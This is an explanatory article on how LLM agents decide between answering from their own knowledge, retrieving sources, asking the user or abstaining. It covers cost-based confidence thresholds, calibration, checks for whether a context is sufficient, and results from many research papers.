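# Deciding when an LLM agent should retrieve sources and when it should answer from what it has

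## The decision: answer, retrieve, ask or abstain

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next, and it learns many facts in the process. It can correctly name the capital of Peru from the question alone, but it can't know that way when a particular user's train leaves, though it may well give a time anyway. Many systems built on LLMs can also look things up, which takes time, costs money and occasionally makes the answer worse. For every question, such a system must therefore choose whether to answer now or retrieve something first.

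Parametric knowledge is the information a model can produce from its training alone. It is named after the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its weaknesses: models confidently produce plausible falsehoods when a question goes beyond their reliable knowledge, they have no information about events after their training ended, and general-purpose models have little knowledge of private or specialised material, including regulations.

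The context is the text the model has when it decides: the question, the conversation so far, any supplied documents, any stored notes that have been loaded, and the results of earlier searches. Retrieval means fetching text from outside the context, by web search, database query or document index. Stored notes that haven't been loaded are outside the context. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, separates an agent's whole store of notes from the part loaded at a given step.

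An LLM becomes an agent when a surrounding program carries out actions based on its output and feeds the results back to it. In the same survey's notation, a<sub>t</sub> ~ π(a<sub>t</sub> | I, o<sub>t</sub>, m<sub>t</sub>) means that at step t the agent picks an action with probabilities that depend on its standing instructions I, its latest observation o<sub>t</sub> and the loaded notes m<sub>t</sub>. A simple example is a prompt in *Learn to Memorize* (2025) that tells the model to reply in one of two formats, either naming a Wikipedia entry to search for or giving a final answer. If the reply names an entry, the program fetches it and the model chooses again.

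The routing decision is that choice for one question at one moment. The router is whatever makes the decision. It may be a written instruction, a numerical threshold, a separate classifier or, as in that prompt, the model itself.

### Four actions

Research set-ups often allow just two actions. In the question-answering task of *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), for example, the agent can only retrieve or answer. An agent talking to a user can answer, retrieve, ask the user a question, or abstain. Thinking for longer before replying counts as answering, since it brings in no outside text.

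An agent should ask when only the user has the missing information. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film, and no search engine can reveal which film the user meant. They argue that the right action also depends on the model, because it can offer the user a choice only if it knows both films. This limits an agent with a search tool less, because a search may turn up the second film.

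When a question is ambiguous, more searching is a poor substitute for asking the user. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, wrote 211 multi-step questions, mainly in Chinese, and planted 463 ambiguities in them. Nine models from 2026, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, could search, ask or answer at each step. At the ambiguous steps, runs that searched and then asked succeeded 93.4% of the time on average. Runs that guessed directly succeeded 56.5% of the time, and runs that searched repeatedly before guessing did no better, at 51.9%. The test design favors asking, because the researchers built each ambiguity so that one clue would resolve it and gave that clue to a simulated user.

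Abstention means declining to give a definite answer. It suits questions that nobody can answer, such as what the weather will be in 2050, an example from *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025). It also suits questions where the information exists but the agent can't get it. For example, the system in *PassiveQA* (2026) abstains when its knowledge base has nothing on the topic, or when the user could not supply what is missing.

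Papers define abstention differently, which matters when comparing their abstention rates. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, treat it as a spectrum that includes partial answers ("I can't answer the question, but I suppose...") and safety refusals, which have nothing to do with missing information. *AgentAbstain* (2026) counts asking the user for a missing detail as abstaining. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) does not count a model as abstaining if it expresses doubt but keeps searching.

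Models have trouble telling which action a situation calls for. Liu, Peng and colleagues gave six models, most of them from 2024, cases where they needed to retrieve a missing document, ask about an ambiguous question, or reason longer about a problem that was too hard for them. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, picked the right remedy in 55% of cases. GPT-4o recognised only 19% of the cases that lacked a document. The typical mistake was to attribute the problem to the user's question. Given a clear request for the best yoga class in New York and an irrelevant document about classes in London, a model might ask whether the user meant London.

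By contrast, the models that Tao and colleagues tested asked too seldom. Qwen3.6-Max asked the user 0.07 questions per task, although 95% of its questions were good. The set-ups probably explain part of the difference. Liu, Peng and colleagues told their models to choose a remedy for their uncertainty, while in the runs reported here, Tao and colleagues gave no hint that anything might be unclear. When they did add a hint, the average F1 score for detecting ambiguity rose from 45.3% to 64.9%, but final accuracy rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

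### Knowing the answer and having it in the text

A router has to settle two things that are easy to run together: whether the model knows the answer, and whether the text in front of it contains the answer. ("Knows" is shorthand. A model knows an answer if it reliably gives the right one with no text to read.)

Suppose the question about the snake now specifies the film: who voiced the snake in the 1967 version? A large model may well know. If it is given a review of the 2016 remake, the review is on topic and names a voice actor for the snake, but doesn't contain the answer. A small model that never learned the answer could instead be given the 1967 cast list, which contains it.

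The same happens in law. Suppose a tenant asks how much notice her landlord must give to end the tenancy. The legislature doubled the period last month, after the model's training ended, and she has pasted in the amended act. The answer is in the text, but the model has learned only the old period, which it will give as readily as it did when that was the law. Now suppose the law has stood unchanged for decades and she has pasted in only her lease. The model may know the answer even though the lease doesn't mention notice.

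In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) looked at questions from real Google searches for which none of the passages their system retrieved contained the answer. The system still answered 11.8% of them correctly, using its parameters or hints in the passages.

If the answer is in neither the model's parameters nor the text, the agent has to retrieve, ask or abstain. If both supply an answer, there is little left to decide unless they disagree. The router then needs a reason to trust one over the other, which in the tenant's case is the date of the amended act. Text that contains everything needed for a definite answer is called sufficient context, but the answer may still be hard to see. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) points out that evidence can be present in a form that hides what matters,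 or without the comparison needed to judge it. The agent then needs to rework the text it has, because fetching more would not help.

### The same choice after every search

After each retrieval, the agent has a new context and must choose again. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, formalizes this process. Let H<sub>t</sub> be the question together with all queries and returned text after t searches. Given H<sub>t</sub>, the agent's policy either issues another query or stops and answers. The agent can search from zero to B times, where B is its budget. Answering immediately means stopping at t = 0, so one rule covers both when to start searching and when to stop.

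Only the text the model has to read changes between one choice and the next, because a search doesn't alter the knowledge in the model's parameters. A router that makes a good choice before the first search but then runs a fixed number of searches therefore handles only part of the problem. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes some agents that undervalue further information and stop early, and others that keep searching when nothing useful is left to find.

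### How systems came to choose

Early systems did not choose at all. Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which pairs a text-generating model with an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages and fetches several passages for every input. In simplified form it computes

p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage),

summing over the fetched passages. It worked well. On the Google questions the system scored 44.5%, against 34.5% for a far larger model with no retrieval. But the sum has no term for answering without a passage, so the system searched even for facts it had already absorbed.

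In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) tested models on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions they generated from a database of facts and tagged with the monthly Wikipedia page views of each question's subject. Models did well on popular subjects and badly on obscure ones, and larger models did only slightly better on the obscure ones. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right and GPT-3 got 19%. Adding one retrieved passage changed 17% of GPT-3's answers across the whole set from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong. When it made a right answer wrong, the passage seldom contained the correct answer.

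Their remedy was a popularity threshold, measured in page views, for each type of question, such as who directed a film or what a person's occupation is. The system retrieved below the threshold and answered directly above it. They chose the thresholds that gave the best accuracy on a set of development questions. The best version, which also had GPT-3 write its own background passages, reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points more than any system without a threshold. The method could also halve the cost of running GPT-3.

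The rule needs a popularity figure, which most real questions lack, and it doesn't take the context into account. Popularity is also a coarse guide. Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, found that models retain commonly discussed kinds of fact even about less common subjects. The threshold also depends on the model. Small models ended up retrieving almost always, and we can't infer a late-2026 model's cut-offs from GPT-3's.

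Labruna, Campos and Azkune (2024), in *When to Retrieve*, dropped the popularity figure and trained the model to request retrieval itself. Their system, Adapt-LLM, starts from Llama-2 7B, a small open model from 2023. They had it answer tens of thousands of training questions without any supplied text, then trained it to give the answer to those it got right and to output a special token meaning "retrieve" for those it got wrong. They also trained it separately to answer the questions it got wrong with a relevant passage attached. In use, the token triggers a search, and the model receives the question again with the top passage.

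| Llama-2 7B on PopQA | Trained on Google questions | Trained on SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieves | 21.4% | 21.2% |
| Always retrieves | 35.9% | 36.6% |
| Adapt-LLM | 36.8% | 38.2% |

The gain over always retrieving is small, partly because Adapt-LLM asked for retrieval on more than 80% of the questions. Its choices were still sensible. It was right on about 62% of the questions it answered directly, and a version that always read a passage did five to seven points worse on them. When it did retrieve, it was right only about a third of the time, largely because of the search tool. In a separate test on SQuAD questions, accuracy was 89% with the correct passage and 22% with the passage the search tool returned. Adapt-LLM gets one search and one passage, so it cannot detect a bad result and try again. Its training labels also record only that the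 model was wrong without retrieval, not whether a search would have corrected it. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, find the same limit across the field, where most methods decide whether to call a tool but not how to handle errors in what it returns.

More recent search agents can search many times and choose when to stop. Developers train them with reinforcement learning that rewards whole attempts that turn out well, but the agents are still weak at deciding when to stop. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a study, SeekBench, in which such agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) documents the opposite fault, mainly in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, where agents judge a search result useless but query again anyway. Allowing one of these models, Qwen3-8B, to answer without evidence made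 it stop earlier, but when it stopped was unrelated to what it had found.

### Two errors

Missed retrieval means answering wrongly without retrieving when retrieval would have given the right answer. The usual cause is false confidence, which means treating the available knowledge or context as enough when it is not. Needless retrieval, which several papers call over-searching, means retrieving when it cannot improve the answer. Both can happen at any point in a run. For example, an agent can stop one search too early, or run a fifth search when the third already answered the question.

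Both definitions compare what the agent did with what would have happened otherwise, so either error can rarely be identified from a single run. Both also depend on the search tool. If no available search could have corrected a wrong answer, it is not a missed retrieval, and the agent should have asked or abstained. In the PopQA experiment, answering alone would have been a missed retrieval on the questions that GPT-3 got right only with a passage. The search was needless on all the others, including those that GPT-3 got wrong with and without the passage, though nobody could have known that beforehand. A needless search can also do harm, since some of those passages led GPT-3 to answer wrongly when it would have been right without them.

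## Setting the level of confidence below which to retrieve

A router that retrieves more often will miss fewer chances to correct a wrong answer, but will run more searches that don't improve the answer. The right balance depends on how likely the current answer is to be wrong, how much a search would help, and how much harm a wrong answer would do. A short calculation turns these three quantities into a threshold.

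### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the agent has an answer ready and can make one search before giving it. Let

- p be the chance that the present answer is right,
- f the chance that retrieval corrects a wrong answer,
- b the chance that retrieval spoils a right one,
- L the loss from a wrong answer, and
- c the cost of retrieving, in the same units as L.

If the agent answers now, its expected loss is (1 − p)L. Retrieving first adds a loss of c, and the search may still fail to correct a wrong answer, with probability (1 − p)(1 − f), or turn a right one wrong, with probability pb. The expected loss is then c + L[(1 − p)(1 − f) + pb].

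Retrieving is better when the second figure is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

(1 − p)f − pb > c/L.

The left side is the net gain in the chance of being right. Solving for p gives the threshold: retrieve when

p < (f − c/L) / (f + b).

Take f = 0.6, b = 0.05 and c = 1. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Loss from a wrong answer (L) | Retrieve when p is below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 |
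| 5 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.15 |
| Any, if retrieval is free (c = 0) | 0.92 |

When an error is only twice as bad as a search, searching is worthwhile only if the agent's current answer is very probably wrong. If L is below c/f, about 1.67 here, the agent should never retrieve.

Even if searching took no time or money, the threshold would be below 1, because retrieval sometimes spoils right answers. At p = 0.95, a search adds 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 to the chance of being right and takes away 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. So when errors are very harmful, the time and money spent on searching hardly matter, and the threshold depends almost entirely on f and b. Cutting b from 0.05 to 0.01 would raise the threshold at L = 100 from 0.91 to 0.97.

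*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows how much these two rates can vary. Llama 3.2 answered 500 arithmetic problems alone, then again after reading a worked solution by another model, Mistral. The solutions corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers (f = 0.40) and spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones (b = 0.27), so accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. At those rates, extra text helps only when p is below 0.59, even if getting it takes no time or money. When the models swapped roles, f was 0.80 and b was 0.06, which puts the break-even point at 0.93. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. The extra text in these tests came from a model rather than a search tool, but the break-even point is calculated the same way for retrieved text.

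*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) derives an equivalent condition for tools in general and uses it to explain why trained agents call tools too often. If training rewards only correct answers, c is effectively zero, so a gain of 0.0001 in the chance of being right is enough to justify a call.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* penalizes retrieval differently. A right answer is worth 1 without a search and γ with one, where γ is between 0 and 1, so the agent should retrieve when γ times the accuracy after retrieval is at least p. In its test on PopQA, always retrieving gave 58% accuracy, which would put the threshold at 0.29 for γ = 0.5. This rule uses the same accuracy after retrieval for every p, so it in effect assumes that a search is as likely to produce the right answer when the model was wrong as when it was right.

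Some systems have a quota of searches instead of a price per search. A quota is best used on the questions where (1 − p)f − pb is largest, which are those with the lowest p if f and b are the same for every question. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of ranking with letting the model search whenever it chose until the quota ran out. On 500 requests to describe people and things from real chat logs, with searches allowed on 40% of them, the ranking scored higher for five of six open models and the same for the sixth. Gemma3-27B's score, for example, rose from 0.67 to 0.71 with the ranking.

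### Adding the option to abstain

Abstaining also carries a loss, a, such as a user's disappointment or a human expert's fee. Abstaining is better than answering now when a is less than (1 − p)L, or equivalently when p is below 1 − a/L. This is a version of Chow's rule (1970) for classifiers that may decline to classify. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't require an exact p. If the loss from abstaining is a fifth of the loss from an error, the system only has to determine whether p is above 0.8, so values of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Likewise, the decision to retrieve depends only on whether p is below the retrieval threshold.

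*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes putting such a threshold into test instructions. The model should answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 9 points for t = 0.9. Answering has a positive expected score exactly when p, the probability that the answer is right, is above t.

When retrieval is available, abstaining is best only if it also beats searching and then answering, which requires a < c + L[(1 − p)(1 − f) + pb]. With the illustrative rates, c = 1, and L = 100, the right side is 41 − 35p, and the best action is as follows.

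| Cost of abstaining (a) | Abstain | Retrieve, then answer | Answer now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | p below 0.95 | never | p above 0.95 |
| 20 | p below 0.60 | p from 0.60 to 0.91 | p above 0.91 |
| 50 | never | p below 0.91 | p above 0.91 |

Medicine has a similar pair of thresholds. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that Pauker and Kassirer identified two probabilities of disease between which testing is worthwhile. Below the lower one, a doctor should rule the disease out without a test, and above the higher one, the doctor should treat without a test.

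The table assumes that the agent must answer after a search, which makes abstaining without searching look better than it is. A real agent can read the results and then abstain. With p = 0.3 and a = 20, abstaining at once costs 20, while searching and then always answering has an expected cost of 30.5. But if the agent could always tell when its answer after the search was still wrong, it would abstain in only 29.5% of cases, for an expected cost of 1 + 0.295 × 20 = 6.9. No agent can tell this reliably. Still, searching first never adds more than the cost of the search, because the agent can abstain afterwards. An agent should therefore abstain without searching only if the cost of a search is high or the search has almost no chance of helping.

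The same formula applies to asking the user a question, where f is the chance that the reply corrects the answer and c is the trouble the question causes the user.

### What the rule assumes

The first assumption is that p is calibrated, meaning that among answers given a confidence of 0.7, about 70% are right. Suppose a model reports 0.95 on questions that it gets right 70% of the time. With L = 100, it will answer directly, at an expected loss of 30, compared with 16.5 for retrieving. A model that reports too little confidence will search needlessly. Zeng and colleagues describe models that underrate their own knowledge and treat tool output as almost certainly right, which makes a tool call seem more useful than it is. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, the gap between Qwen3-8B's raw stated confidence and its accuracy on PopQA averaged 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1. Correcting the confidence scores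 using a set of questions with known answers cut the gap to 0.029.

Applying the rule also requires measured values of f and b. Ordinary logs don't contain them because, as *ToolGate* (2026) notes, each run shows what happened either with the tool call or without it. A developer has to run the same questions with and without retrieval. Then f is the share of the answers that were wrong without retrieval that it corrected, and b is the share of the answers that were right without retrieval that it spoiled. The PopQA figures for GPT-3 in the previous section, 17% corrected and 10% spoiled, are shares of all questions, so they correspond to (1 − p)f and pb.

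Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, apply this procedure to the related choice of whether a model should revise a draft answer about a company's financial reports. They revise every draft in a calibration set, measure how many missing facts the revision recovers and how many correct ones it damages, and calculate the threshold from those two rates. In tests on three open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters, a generic "check and revise" step recovered 8.1% of the missing facts and damaged 6.7% of the correct ones. At those rates, revising recovers more facts than it damages only if at least 45% of the required facts are missing or wrong.

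Web search can be nearly as mixed in its effects. In one test by Wu and colleagues, it improved 44% of GPT-OSS-120B's weaker answers and worsened 32% of its good ones. If we treat these rates as f and b, the threshold is 0.58 even with free searches, far below the 0.92 in the illustration.

The rates must come from questions similar to those the agent will be asked. Reitich estimated them on arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity and used them to predict accuracy on new problems. When the new problems had the same mix of levels, the predictions were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. When they all came from a single level, the average error was 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced that error to 3.8 points. Rates measured on trivia questions are therefore a poor basis for setting a threshold for questions about tax law.

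Ideally f and b would be specific to each question, but they are hard to predict. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on the models' internal states. The classifiers predicted fairly well whether a model would fail unaided, but not whether a search would help, since that also depends on what the search returns. For now, it is practical to estimate p for each question and use average values of f and b for each type of question.

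The rule accounts for only the next search, so the agent should apply it again after each one, with a new p and, if the search found nothing, probably a lower f.

### Who should do the arithmetic

Models that are told the trade-offs and left to decide respond to the instructions, but not accurately. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions, although it was told to abstain only when its confidence was below 10%. In another test, RiskEval, models abstained about equally often whatever the stated penalty for errors, and applying a threshold to their stated confidence afterwards gave better results.

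Models decide better when they are given the probabilities as well as the costs. *Calibrate-Then-Act* had Qwen3-8B play a game in which it could pay to check boxes for a prize before choosing one. The model followed the best strategy in 94% of games when told the chance that each box held the prize, and in 23% when not told. On PopQA, where the probabilities were estimates, the average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293. A program can compare p with the threshold so that the model doesn't have to.

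### Setting thresholds from a maximum error rate

L is often hard to estimate. A developer can instead set a maximum acceptable error rate and look for thresholds that keep errors within it. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) do this in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* for an LLM judge, which sees a question and another model's answer, without a reference answer, and decides whether the answer is true or false.

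The system first has the judge rule from its parametric knowledge, and accepts the verdict if the judge's uncertainty is no higher than a first threshold. Otherwise, it searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and has the judge rule again. It accepts the new verdict if the uncertainty is no higher than a second threshold, and abstains if not. The uncertainty score comes from the probabilities that the judge assigns to "True" and "False", and is highest when they are equal.

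To set the thresholds, the researchers run both modes on a set of labelled examples. For every possible pair of thresholds, they count how many verdicts the system would accept and how many of these would be wrong. They then use the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard statistical method that allows for chance in the sample, to calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. For example, 80 errors among 500 accepted verdicts is a rate of 16%, but the 95% upper limit is about 19%. Among the pairs whose upper limit is within the target error rate, they choose the one with the most accepted verdicts.

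The guarantee applies to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. If the upper limit is within the target, the error rate among accepted verdicts is too, with 95% confidence. This error rate is an average, so the guarantee doesn't cover any single verdict, and the errors could be concentrated in one type of question. The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the system abstains. It depends on the labels, which in the main experiments came from another LLM that compared each answer with a reference answer.

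The guarantee has two further limits. It doesn't strictly cover the pair the researchers choose, because they choose the best of a great many pairs. A conservative version corrects for this but accepts far fewer verdicts on hard questions. The guarantee also assumes that the questions, the models and the quality of the search results stay the same. When the researchers repeated the searches about three months later on two of the datasets, many of the top results had changed, but average error rates stayed within the target.

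They tested four judge models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. The average error rate was at or below the target in every configuration, though an average doesn't show how often individual calibrations exceeded it. The table gives the share of verdicts accepted at a 20% error target when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers.

| Dataset | Judge alone | With retrieval | With retrieval, conservative version |
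|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 5% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |

The 100% figures mean only that the judge was wrong less than 20% of the time once it had search results, so the system didn't need to abstain. At a stricter 5% error target, no judge could accept more than 21% of verdicts on any dataset. A better uncertainty score helped in some cases. For example, fine-tuning the judge to predict its own errors raised the accepted share on PopQA at the 5% target from 0% to 71%.

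On HotpotQA, most of the gain came from the second prompt rather than the retrieved evidence, although the researchers credit the evidence. When they ran the second mode with the search results left blank as a control, the system accepted 57% of verdicts at the 20% target, compared with 5% for the judge alone and 74% with real results.

The method also doesn't try to limit searches, since it maximises only the number of accepted verdicts. On TriviaQA at the 20% target, Qwen3-14B could have met the target on at least 84% of the answers without any search, but the chosen thresholds accepted only about 45% without one and sent the rest to the web. A developer who pays for each search would need to add that cost to the objective. A developer who wants to use the method for an agent's own answers would have to recalibrate it on questions with known answers.

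## Checking whether the facts in the context are enough

The decision to retrieve depends largely on p, the chance that the agent's current answer is right. When the agent already has some text, p depends a great deal on whether that text contains the answer. A router can check this using only the question and the text.

### What makes a context sufficient

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "sufficient context" for text that contains everything needed for a definite answer. A context is insufficient if that information is missing, incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. Formally, a question has sufficient context if and only if some answer to it is plausible given the information in that context.

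"Plausible" means only that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place when the question asks for a birthplace. It needn't be true. A biography that gives the wrong birthplace is still sufficient context, and a model that relies on it will answer wrongly. (For legal text, the test must also cover date and jurisdiction.)

A passage can be relevant to a question without being sufficient to answer it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question asking which laboratory had the room 404 that the "Page Not Found" error code is named after. A passage explaining that a mistyped address can cause the error is very relevant, but it doesn't name a laboratory. A passage that says the room was at CERN is sufficient, whether or not the story is true.

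Relevance can also be judged one passage at a time, while sufficiency depends on everything in the model's context. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (Li, Li et al., 2026) borrows this distinction from legal scholarship on evidence. In one of its cases, a user asked how many days a camera's remote shutter release took to arrive. The agent's memory system retrieved a record of the order on February 5 and several other notes about photography, but not the record of the arrival on February 10. Every note was on topic, but together they didn't contain enough information to work out the answer, five days.

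Counting relevant hits can therefore favor the wrong system. On 500 questions about long chat histories, the memory system A-Mem retrieved at least one message marked as containing the answer 82.2% of the time, compared with 64.8% for Mem0, another memory system. But a model that was given the reference answers judged A-Mem's results sufficient to answer the question 38.0% of the time, compared with 48.0% for Mem0.

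Sufficiency also differs from entailment, which means that one particular answer follows from the text. A router can't test for entailment because it doesn't have the right answer. The two tests can also give different results. Suppose two people share a name, and the text describes one while the answer key is about the other. The text is sufficient because it gives a definite answer, but it doesn't entail the answer in the key.

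Joren and colleagues add rules for three difficult cases, one of which is questions that take several steps. For these, the text must state every link, and the model may combine up to four of them. Text that says only that Bob's mother was born in New York isn't enough to determine where Bob was born, but it would be enough if it also said that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

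When the question is ambiguous, the text must distinguish the possible meanings and supply the answer. For example, if the question is "What sport does Mia play?", a text saying that Mia from New York plays basketball and Mia from California plays volleyball is sufficient because it covers both people the user could mean. The agent still doesn't know which Mia the user meant, so it should give both answers or ask.

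An ambiguous text is enough to answer from only if it also contains something that resolves the ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text also mentions that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille this weekend, the answer is almost certainly France.

### Using a model as the judge

To see whether a model can apply this definition, Joren and colleagues had people label 115 question-text pairs. They chose hard cases, in which the insufficient texts often mention the person or thing the question is about. They prompt the model to list the smaller questions it would have to settle, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic, and to answer each one before judging whether the text is sufficient.

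| Judge | Needs the right answer? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, shown one worked example | No | 93.0% |
| FLAMe, a grading model with 24 billion parameters | No | 87.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | No | 87.0% |
| TRUE-NLI, an entailment model | Yes | 82.6% |
| Looking for the right answer's wording in the text | Yes | 80.9% |

The best judge made eight mistakes. With only 115 cases, its true accuracy on questions like these could be anywhere from about 87% to 96%.

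### What models do with insufficient text

Joren and colleagues then used this judge to sort questions from three test sets. FreshQA has questions whose answers change over time, while Musique and HotpotQA have many questions that require combining facts from several passages. The judge labeled the text sufficient for 77.4% of the FreshQA questions but only 44.6% of the Musique questions, even though Musique comes with its own passages.

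They tested three large models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a smaller one, Gemma 2 27B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with sufficient text, then with insufficient text.

| Model | FreshQA | Musique | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.1 / 44.1 | 83.4 / 61.4 | 71.9 / 59.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 / 41.2 | 83.4 / 49.5 | 67.5 / 49.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 / 33.3 | 74.0 / 40.4 | 66.7 / 38.3 |
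| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 / 6.9 | 23.3 / 10.1 | 64.1 / 37.9 |

Sufficient text clearly helps, but the paper reports that the large models also correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient text. This is close to the range in the table.

The researchers think the main reason is that the models could already answer many of the questions without the text. GPT-4o got 48.0% of the HotpotQA questions right with no text. But the effect persisted when they removed the questions that a model could answer unaided, so they looked for other causes. Some questions have only two possible answers, so a guess is often right. Some texts supply one missing fact, and the model can fill in the rest from its training. For example, one question is about the role that an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The text lists the film's actresses but not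 their television roles, which the model has to recall. In other cases, the model picked the intended meaning of an ambiguous question, the model followed a chain of reasoning that the judge considered too long, or the judge was wrong.

The share of right answers also depends heavily on the questions. On the hand-labelled cases where the text was insufficient, the three large models got only 10% to 23% right, abstained on 50% to 62%, and got the rest wrong.

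Supplying text also made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and on 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. The researchers suggest that the mere presence of text makes models more confident. Part of the drop, though, comes from retrieval giving the models the information they needed. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, where refusing to answer from memory is sensible and the supplied web pages were usually sufficient.

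Wrong answers are better evidence of a problem. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no text and 66.1% when given insufficient text. Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because the second figure covers only the questions for which retrieval failed, and those may be harder.

Newer models have a related weakness. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 decide whether the literature supported or refuted 406 claims in molecular biology. The model agreed with experts in 60.3% of cases when given one abstract that the experts had cited, and in 52.2% when given five abstracts from a search. It tended to judge a claim refuted when the text neither supported nor refuted it.

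### Why "insufficient, so abstain" is a poor rule

A router could abstain whenever the judge finds the text insufficient. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o answered 59.5% of those questions correctly, and this rule would have withheld those answers. In the terms of the previous section, p was 0.595, so abstaining is better than answering only if it is less than 40.5% as bad as an error. On the hand-labelled cases with insufficient text, GPT-4o's p was 0.231, which raises that threshold to 76.9%. The same verdict can therefore justify different actions, depending on how likely the model is to know the answer anyway. The rule also leaves out searching and asking the user.

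A developer can impose the same rule by accident, with an instruction to answer only from the supplied text. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model that answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no supplied text. Given that instruction and three true but off-topic passages, it abstained in all 147 runs. Even ordinary search results made it about six points less accurate than no text. It correctly named the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team without text, but with the search results it replied that it didn't have enough information.

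Joren and colleagues instead fit a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict from the sufficiency verdict and the model's own confidence whether the answer will be wrong. The system abstains when the predicted risk is above a cut-off, which the developer can raise to answer more questions or lower to make fewer errors. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the questions in HotpotQA, its accuracy on them was more than 5 percentage points higher than with confidence alone. Gemma gained more than 10 points at the strictest settings. On Musique, however, the verdict had zero weight in the regression for Gemma, which was wrong so often that its confidence alone predicted most of the errors.

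Training a model to abstain worked less well. The researchers retrained Llama 3.1 8B on 2,000 examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 of them that had insufficient text. The model then abstained on 38.8% of Musique questions, down from 53.6%, and gave more wrong answers.

### Naming what is missing

*S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) trains a small judge, based on Llama 3.2 3B, to identify what evidence is missing as well as whether there is enough, so that the agent knows what to search for. After each search, the judge reads the question and the evidence collected so far. If the evidence is insufficient, it describes each missing item in four fields: its category (such as a relation or an attribute), the person or thing it concerns, the fact needed, and a short description.

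The program turns the first item into a search query by adding the second and third fields to the original question. It retrieves six documents, and another model picks out the useful sentences by number, so it can't reword them. The program adds those sentences to the evidence, and the judge reads the evidence again. This process repeats for up to four searches.

Much of the system's success comes from having the judge name the missing information. With Llama 3 8B writing the answers, the system's answer exactly matched the expected one for 43.3% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 27.5% without the judge and 39.2% with an untrained judge that filled in the same fields.

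The judge is cautious. In 31.60% of the test questions, it labeled the evidence insufficient although the search had found every page listed in the answer key. In 6.44%, it labeled the evidence sufficient although the search had missed at least one of those pages. Both figures are shares of all the questions, so they understate the judge's error rates on contexts with all the pages and on contexts missing some. In another HotpotQA run of the same system, the search found all the pages for 52.7% of questions. If the share was similar here, the judge rejected about 60% of the contexts with all the pages and accepted about 14% of the others.

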